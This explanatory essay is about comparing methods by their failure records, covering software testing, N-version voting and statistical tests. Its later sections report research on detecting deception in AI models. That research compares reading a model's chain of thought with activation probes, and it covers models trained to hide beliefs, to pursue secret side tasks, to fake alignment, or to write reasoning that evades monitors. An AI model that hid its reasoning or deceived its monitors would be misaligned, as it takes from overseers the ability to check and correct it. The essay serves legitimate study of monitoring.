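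Littlewood and Wright point out that restarting the test after a failure also discards evidence against the software. A failure on one of the first few demands suggests that the software is poor. If the company repeated the test often enough, the software would eventually pass without any repairs.

They propose counting all the demands and failures together, as if the repair had left the failure rate unchanged. With one failure, the same 99 per cent confidence takes 6,635 demands in total. If the software fails on demand 1,000, it must then handle another 5,635 without failing.

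This rule can still make the second test shorter than the first if the failure comes late. Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, based on the chance that the software will handle its next demands correctly, which always makes the next test longer than the original. Salako and Muhammad's totals for a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure and 9,229 with one, come from the same calculation. The total roughly doubles because the expected failure rate after r failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 2), and the first failure doubles the numerator.

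An engineer who understands the fault may object that neither rule gives credit for removing it. If the repair changes the software's behaviour only in the situations that triggered the fault, the new version would have passed every trial that the old one passed, and the failure would not happen again. On this view, the evaluator should count the earlier successes and ignore the failure. The table shows how many more failure-free demands each approach requires.

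| Failure on demand | Start again | Count the failure, same confidence in the rate | Count the failure, same prediction | Ignore the repaired failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 | 4,602 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 | 3,603 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 | 2,570 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 | 1 |

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rules may look pessimistic, but reply that nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed to the overall failure rate. The little evidence they had suggested that some faults contribute thousands of times less than others, so repairing one may barely reduce the rate.

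Ignoring repaired failures is especially misleading when there have been several. Suppose the software fails ten times in 4,602 demands, each time because of a different fault, and its developers repair all ten. If the repaired failures are ignored, its record looks the same as that of software that has never failed. But because ten kinds of failure have been seen once each, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind on the next demand is about 0.2 per cent, twice the permitted failure rate. After a single failure, the same estimate is 0.02 per cent, so the engineer's objection is much more reasonable.

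A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Wright admit that their rules don't account for a repair that makes the software much worse. Knight and Leveson installed their corrections so that they could switch them on and off. An evaluator who can do this can run all the earlier tests with and without the repair and check that only the wrong answers change. If so, most of the earlier evidence still applies, although a new fault could affect situations that the tests didn't cover.

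Salako and Zhao describe later research on "improvement arguments", which use an old system's record to judge a new one that is probably no worse. Suppose an evaluator trusts the old version apart from the known fault, and is 95 per cent sure that the repair did no harm. If a harmful repair would cause a failure in one demand in 100, then 300 clean demands lower the chance that the repair was harmful from 5 to about 0.3 per cent. If it would cause a failure in one demand in 1,000, the chance falls only to about 3.8 per cent. The amount of new testing should therefore depend on how much damage the repair could plausibly have done.

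### Combining methods that fail at different times

When people can't repair a method, they may be able to use a second method to catch its failures. Suppose two tests for a disease each miss 1 per cent of cases, and doctors treat anyone who tests positive on either. If the tests miss patients independently, both miss 0.01 per cent of cases. If they always miss the same patients, both miss 1 per cent, and the second test adds nothing. More generally, if each test misses a share p of the cases and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

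P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

A correlation of only 0.1 between the two tests' misses raises the share that both miss to about 0.11 per cent, eleven times what it would be if their misses were independent.

Two tests can have correlated failures even if their developers never met, because some cases are harder than others. If each test misses half of the hardest 2 per cent of cases and no others, each misses 1 per cent overall. If their failures were independent across all cases, both would miss the same case only 0.01 per cent of the time. But if they are independent only within the hard cases, both miss the same quarter of those, or 0.5 per cent of all cases.

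Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as some engineers assumed when they let several programs vote on the answer. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program produced 241 results per test. The researchers counted a failure if any of these differed from the results of a reference program, which had already run on several million test cases.

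Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives about 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

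Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent this kind of programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections. The critics thought the students in the experiment had worked too casually, the problem was too small and 200 acceptance cases were too few. They believed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

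Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, and that the critics had never tested whether failures in their own experiments were independent. The critics had instead counted identical faults, although different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed more rigorously, also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, helped analyse it. These results are strong evidence against assuming independence, but all the programs were small and students wrote most or all of them.

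Voting was well worth having, though the dispute can obscure this. The individual programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while groups of three that used majority voting failed on about 40. Someone who assumed that the programs failed independently would have predicted from their individual failure rates that the groups would fail on only about one input in a million.

Ron and colleagues found the same pattern with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of those could not have failed because at least two of their programs had never failed on their own.

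Using different AI models can help. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. When five programs voted, the share of problems solved without error rose from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, that figure fell below 30 per cent.

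### Weaknesses that AI safety techniques share

Developers of AI systems also combine safety techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines seven techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. Ten techniques that each had a 10 per cent chance of failing would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, and one time in ten if their failures always coincided.

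Three of the techniques take relatively few resources to use with current models: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI system's ratings, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could make all three fail. In one, the model learns early in its development to pretend to share its developers' aims. In another, checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training.

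Dung and Mai suggest combining two techniques with mostly different weaknesses. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the other is representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity. But they think both could still fail if a model generalises from its training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai's conceptual analysis uses existing research to reason about what might defeat each technique. They did not measure how often any technique fails, and they call their conclusions exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions, so counting shared weaknesses can't replace measuring the correlation between failures. But shared weaknesses do give developers a reason to check for that correlation before they rely on several techniques together.

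### A partner with no known failures

An evaluator can't measure the correlation between two methods' failures if either method has never failed. When Ron and colleagues compared programs in different languages, the correlation was undefined for 615 of the 761 pairs because at least one program in the pair had no failures.

Suppose an evaluator wants to use B as a backup for A, so that the combination fails only when both do. The evaluator then needs to know how often B fails in the situations where A fails. Even if B's trials resembled A's, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that B's 200 trials included such a situation. The combination can't fail more often than A alone, but the evaluator has almost no evidence that it fails less often.

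A's recorded failures allow a better test, in which the evaluator tries B in the 12 situations where A failed. If B handles all 12, the upper bound on how often B fails when A does is about 22 per cent. Since A fails in 0.012 per cent of trials, the combination would fail in at most about 0.0027 per cent. Showing this by testing the combination directly would take more than 110,000 trials without a failure.

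This calculation treats the 12 situations as a random sample of A's failures. They involve only nine failure modes, and if each mode counts as one trial, the upper bound rises to about 28 per cent. It could be higher if B does worse on A's undiscovered modes. Still, if A had no recorded failures either, the evaluator would not know which situations to test B in first.

### Failures that attackers can use

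Publishing a failure can also help people who want to cause it. Suppose the circle mistake affects one input in 10,000 by chance. An attacker who has read about it might be able to fly missiles in a formation that triggers it every time. If one input in 1,000 comes from such an attacker, the mistake causes failures on about 11 inputs in 10,000 instead of one.

This objection matters little when nobody is trying to cause failures. A drug's side effects don't become more common because a journal describes them. The objection matters most when developers can't repair a flaw quickly and attackers probably wouldn't have found it otherwise. Developers can reduce the risk by repairing the flaw before they publish it. They can also publish the number and severity of failures and give the details only to evaluators and affected users. But other users may then be unable to plan, because avoiding a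 failure often requires the same details as causing one.

Even when secrecy is justified, it isn't a reason to prefer a method with no recorded failures. Such a method may have flaws that an attacker could find first, and its users would not have prepared for them.

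## When two failure records can be compared

Two failure rates can both be accurate and still not be worth comparing. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the new treatment could look better only because its patients had one less year in which to die, and enrolling more patients would not help. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this example to explain a common mistake in AI safety testing. Testers try to get an AI model to respond to harmful requests and report the share for which they succeed. Other people then compare these rates to decide which model is safer or which testing method is more effective.

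Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing numbers from two failure records is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the numbers estimate are worth comparing, unlike two-year and three-year survival. The second, measurement validity, is that each number is a sound estimate of its quantity.

One published study reported success rates of 89 per cent for one testing method and 31 per cent for another. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the study effectively counted a request as a success for the first method if any of 392 responses was harmful, but used only one response per request for the second. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, a tester with one response succeeds 1 per cent of the time and a tester with 392 succeeds 98 per cent of the time. The gap between the two reported rates therefore doesn't show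 which method works better.

Measurement validity can fail even when both numbers have the same definition. Testers often let another AI model judge whether each response is harmful, and the judge may make different mistakes with different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each respond harmfully to half of the requests, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from either. It nevertheless reports a rate of 60 per cent for one model and 46 per cent for the other. These figures fit a judge that catches 90 per cent of one model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its harmless ones, compared with 76 and 16 per cent for the other model. Anyone who knows these percentages can correct the result:

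true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50

Researchers rarely measure a judge's errors separately for each model. Kaur adds that a failure rate is never a property of a model alone, because changing the test procedure, the scoring rule or how testers choose requests changes the rate without changing the model.

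### Seven conditions

The same reasoning applies to any two failure records. As before, P(x) and Q(x) are how common situation x is in real use and in the tests, and h(x) is the chance that the method fails in it. Let n be the exposure, d(x) the chance that people notice and record such a failure, and c(x) its average harm. Then

expected number of entries = n × Σ Q(x) × h(x) × d(x)

expected harm per use = Σ P(x) × h(x) × c(x)

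An evaluator can count the entries but wants to know the harm. Seven conditions must hold for the evaluator to work out the harm from the count. The evaluator must know n, know d, relate Q to P, and estimate c. The chance of failure, h, must mean the same thing in both records and apply to the version that people will use. The tests must also be hard enough to provoke a failure, because otherwise the record contains little information about h.

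| Condition | What goes wrong without it | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning of failure | One record includes minor faults that the other leaves out | Recount if the raw results survive. If one definition is broader, its count is an upper limit for the narrower one. Otherwise, test again |
| Same population of situations | One method met easier cases | Reweight the results if both methods met every kind of situation, or bound the difference. Test again in situations that one method never met |
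| Known exposure | Nobody can turn the count into a rate | Estimate the minimum exposure from sales or logs, which gives a maximum for the recorded rate. Otherwise, test again |
| Known detection and reporting | The method with less observant or less honest testers looks better | Divide by the share of failures recorded, or by its lowest plausible value. If that is close to zero, test again with positive controls |
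| Comparable severity | The method with gentler tests looks better | Test again, because no calculation shows how a method would have done in harsher tests |
| Same version | The record describes a method that nobody will use | Keep the results that the change can't have affected, and repeat the other tests |
| Comparable harm per failure | A blown fuse counts as much as a lethal dose | Weight each failure by its harm. For a method without failures, estimate the worst that one could do |

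Researchers can use the same word for a failure and still count different things. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which a misleading hint had changed an AI model's answer, and measured how often the reasoning that the model wrote before answering acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.6 per cent when a panel of three AI models also judged the cases that the search had missed. It was 69.7 per cent with a separate AI judge, which looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer and not just mentioned in passing.

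The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve when Young used the search and the panel, but seventh when he used the separate judge. Someone who compares one model's score from one study with another model's score from a second might therefore be comparing two judges. Young could recount because he had kept every case. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that testers cannot correct most such problems afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs.

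Two failure records can still be compared when a condition for comparing them isn't met, if the evaluator knows which method the resulting error favors. If one method faced harsher tests and more observant testers than the other and still failed less often, correcting for those differences would only increase its lead. This argument seldom applies to a method with no recorded failures, because gentle tests and poor reporting are two of the most likely explanations for such a record.

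The evaluator knows that A has 12 recorded failures in 100,000 trials and B has none in 200. Suppose A's testers counted late answers as failures and B's didn't. The evaluator can read A's 12 entries and, if 8 are late answers, reduce the count to 4. B has no entries to read, but if its testers kept the outputs, someone can search all 200 for late answers. If the evaluator instead learns that A's testers recorded only half of its failures, A's count rises to 24. The evaluator may also learn from A's entries which version failed and how much harm each failure did, but has to work out from B's design what a failure could do. If B's tests were easier than A's, or left out situations that A's included, only new tests can correct for that.

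These corrections leave A's failure rate between 4 and 24 in 100,000. B's upper bound of 1.5 per cent is about 60 times the top of that range. So even if the two records met all seven conditions, we could not tell from them which method fails less often, because B has had too few trials.

### Running both methods on the same cases

Testers can meet most of the conditions by running both methods on the same cases and having the same people judge the results by the same standard. If one method then fails more often, the difference can't be due to harder cases.

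Doctors have the same problem when they choose between diagnostic tests. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, recommend that reviews comparing two tests include only studies that gave both to the same patients and checked them against the same reference standard. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports that Takwoingi and colleagues found only 31 per cent of the available studies compared tests directly, and that their results differed from those of the other studies. *Proportional odds ratio model for comparison of diagnostic tests in meta-analysis* suggests assigning the tests at random when a patient can't take both. In *Decision-Making about Healthcare Related Tests and Diagnostic Strategies*, professionals who read tables comparing two tests did not always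 realise that the evidence was weaker because different studies had examined each test.

Suppose that testers run A and B on the same 1,000 unusually hard cases. Both methods fail on 30, only A fails on 9, only B fails on 2, and neither fails on the other 959. The cases where both methods did the same show how hard the set was, but not which method is better, so the evaluator can set them aside and look at the remaining 11. If the methods were equally good, each of these 11 failures would be as likely to be A's as B's, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that A would have at least 9 of them is

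(55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ ≈ 3.3 per cent

The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is twice that, about 6.5 per cent. Statisticians call this calculation the sign test.

If the testers had instead run A on 1,000 cases and B on a different 1,000, with the same totals of 39 and 32 failures, the evidence would have been much weaker. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 40 per cent of the time, partly because one set of cases could happen to be harder.

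Young used McNemar's test, an approximation to the sign test that works well for large numbers. Its statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of cases in which only the first method fails and c is the number in which only the second fails. For 9 and 2 the statistic is about 4.45, which gives a p-value of 3.5 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent from the exact sign test. With so few cases, whether the result meets the customary 5 per cent threshold would depend on which test is used.

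The 6.5 per cent is not the probability that the methods are equally good. An evaluator who started with a uniform prior for A's share of the cases where only one method failed would now be about 98 per cent sure that A fails more often on cases like these. Someone who has to choose today shouldn't reject B just because the result narrowly missed a threshold. But ordinary cases may differ from hard ones, and B's two failures may have done more harm than A's nine.

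Paired tests can also be biased. Leeflang and Reitsma point out that the patients who receive both tests in a study may be people who would not normally get both. Knowing one method's result can also influence how judges assess the other's. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Vali, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 100 studies that compared tests. This risk applied to 59 of them, and in 40 of those it was unclear whether the people interpreting one test already knew the other's result.

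Running B only on the 12 situations where A failed can show whether B would make a good backup, but not whether B is better, because A cannot outperform B on any of them. The testers also need cases where A succeeded. If they stored all 100,000 of A's test cases, they could run B on those. Even if B never fails, A must fail at least six times for the sign test to give a p-value below 5 per cent, which takes about 50,000 ordinary cases.

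### Choosing when one failure rate is unknown

Evaluators often have to choose between methods before anyone can run 50,000 trials. A common rule is to pick the method with the lower expected loss, which is the average harm over the failure rates a method might have, weighted by each rate's probability.

By this rule, A can be the right choice even if B is probably better. Under the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, B has a 72 per cent chance of failing less often than A. But the chance that B fails in its next use is about 0.05 per cent, four times as high as A's, because B might fail very often. A therefore has the lower expected loss unless B's failures do less than about a quarter as much harm as A's.

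Some people would avoid B simply because they don't know its failure rate. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns to show how common this attitude is. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People win a prize if they draw the colour they bet on, and many prefer the 50–50 urn whichever colour they have to bet on. No assignment of probabilities can justify preferring it for both colours. Someone who avoids the unknown urn when betting on red must think it has less than a 50 per cent chance of giving red. Avoiding it when betting on black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100 per cent.

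Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this is irrational. Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that people can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives them exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning with the mystery urn, whatever it contains. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later worked out a rule that permits the preference. When the evidence fits many sets of probabilities, a person following the rule judges each option by its worst expected result among them. Salako and Zhao's worst-case confidence in software is a similar idea.

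Raiffa's argument doesn't apply to B, since no coin toss can protect B's users if B fails 1 per cent of the time. But an evaluator who always judged by the worst case would hardly ever adopt a better method, because almost any new method has a higher upper bound on its failure rate than an old one with a long record.

A hospital can also have a reason to prefer A even if it doesn't mind unknown probabilities. Suppose that B has a 99 per cent chance of never failing and a 1 per cent chance of failing in 1.2 per cent of uses. In a single use, A and B each have a 0.012 per cent chance of failing. Over 100,000 uses, both have an expected 12 failures, but A will have roughly 12, while B will have either none or about 1,200. A hospital that could cope with 12 injuries but not 1,200 should choose A.

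The choice also depends on whether people can reverse it later. Suppose B is either ten times better than A or a hundred times worse, and the evaluator is 90 per cent confident it is better. The table gives the expected number of failures in 100,000 uses.

| Policy | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| Use A throughout | 12 |
| Use B throughout | 121 |
| Start with B, but return to A if B fails in the first 1,000 uses | 2.5 |

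If B is the bad method, it will almost certainly fail within 1,000 uses and usually within 100, so its users suffer about one failure before they return to A. If B is the good method, it will probably get through those 1,000 uses without failing, and they will keep it. This works only if people notice failures quickly and can still switch. A hospital can stop using a scanner the same day, but if an implant starts to fail after ten years, surgeons may already have put it into thousands of patients.

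When a choice is hard to reverse, testing beforehand can serve the same purpose. If testers ran B 1,000 times without putting anyone at risk, and the hospital adopted it only if it never failed, the expected number of failures would be about 2.4. Without the test, the best policy is to use A, which has 12 expected failures. The test is worth running if it costs less than the hospital would pay to prevent 9.6 failures.

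Testing takes time, however, and people may be using the worse method meanwhile. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments that regulate AI. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

### Detecting deception in AI models

AI developers face a similar choice when they look for ways to detect deception. One method is to look for signs of dishonesty in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Another AI model often does this. The other method is a probe, a small program trained to recognise lies from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

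Researchers have documented many failures of written reasoning. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints for 445 logic puzzles. The model's reasoning mentioned 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also leave out what influenced them when they respond to ordinary prompts. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that a model may also write no reasoning, or write it in a code that nobody can follow.

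Probes looked much better at first. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes that recognised deceptive arguments with more than 90 per cent accuracy in some models, but did no better than guessing on the smallest ones. Other probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), those probes partly reacted to conversations about deception, whether or not the model was deceiving anyone. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes pick up accidental features of their training data, and that a standard type of probe did poorly on a more varied set of deceptive responses.

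In the early results, one team reported that its probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and corrected an error in how the threshold was set. The share of deceptive responses caught fell to 73.2 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also ran both kinds of detector on the same cases. They trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. For example, one model assumed its user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating her words into French, but said it had no information about her gender when she asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5. Two probes had scored 0.85 and 0.81 on models that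 lied because a prompt told them to. On the trained models, the probes scored 0.52 and 0.65, while an AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82.

This comparison is paired, but it has a problem with detection. To be confident that a model was lying, Cooney and colleagues removed any case in which its reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this favours a judge that reads the reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals 80 of them in its reasoning. Such a judge catches those 80 and no others, while a probe catches 85 per cent of the revealed lies and 85 per cent of the rest. If researchers keep only the 80 revealed lies, they will report that this judge caught 100 per cent and the probe 85 per cent. Over all 100 lies, the probe did better, catching 85 while the judge caught 80.

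The selection doesn't explain why the probes did so badly on the remaining cases. The study is therefore good evidence that reading the reasoning beats these two probes when a lie is visible there, but it doesn't show which is better for other lies.

Newer probes have done better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on about 153,000 conversations, and the most complex ones combined information from many layers of a model and many words of text. They tested the probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing what the user had asked. With thresholds set to flag 1 per cent of innocent steps, the best probe caught more of the harmful steps than the AI monitors it was compared with, by 25 to 28 percentage points for one large model. But those monitors saw only the agents' actions, so this result doesn't show that probes are better than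 reading the agents' reasoning. *Telling FIBS* describes monitors that can also read the reasoning as the most powerful kind.

They also tried their probes on eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models and 0.63 on the worst. They counted only lies that a monitor had spotted in the model's reasoning, so these scores don't show how well the probes catch unspoken lies either. Because these probes are new, the older probes' failures don't count directly against them, and their success doesn't make the older ones more reliable.

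What counts as a failure also differs between the two records. In the hint experiments, the reasoning fails if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, whereas a probe fails if it misses a lie or flags an honest statement. A model can leave out a hint without deceiving anyone. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* argues that monitoring can work even if the reasoning isn't completely faithful. The 2 per cent of helpful hints that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged should therefore not be compared with a probe's score.

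It is harder to know when a model is deceiving someone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. The three, who work at Google DeepMind, told the company's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie. In other tests, a model may think the scenario is fiction and be playing a part. Smith and colleagues also warn that if researchers take labels from a model's written reasoning, they will label any deception missing from that reasoning as honest, and a probe that detects it will be counted as giving a false alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) also cites warnings against treating a probe's score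 as direct access to a model's beliefs.

Hollinsworth and colleagues show one way to make labels depend less on the reasoning. They asked models each multiple-choice question ten times without any pressure and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then gave the model a hint that favoured another answer. If it switched, they took its new answer to contradict its real belief. Their best probes were almost perfect on such cases for most of the larger models. Testing both a reader of the reasoning and a probe on cases like these would compare them more fairly than either record does alone, though a hint could sometimes change a model's belief.

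The remaining conditions concern real use. Most of the lies in these studies came from models that researchers had instructed, pressured or trained to lie, and lies that arise in other ways may look different in both the reasoning and the activations. Honest behaviour will also be far more common in real use than in the tests. If one step in 10,000 is deceptive, a detector that catches 75 per cent of deceptive steps and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones will raise about 133 false alarms for every deceptive step it catches. No detector's score measures the harm of a missed lie, which depends on what the model is doing at the time.

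For now, the evidence favours using probes and also reading the model's reasoning. A probe takes little compute to run and might catch lies that never appear in the reasoning, and a developer who finds it useless can switch it off. But a developer who made a model's reasoning unreadable because probes seemed to work might have to train a new model to get it back. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that several leading models' reasoning was easy to follow and fairly complete, although they didn't test models that deliberately evade monitoring. They warn that changes in training or model design could end this. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers from several leading AI companies, call monitoring a model's reasoning a "fragile opportunity" in the title of their paper. No study has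 yet shown that probes catch enough of the lies a reader would miss, or miss few enough of those a reader would catch, to justify giving up readable reasoning.
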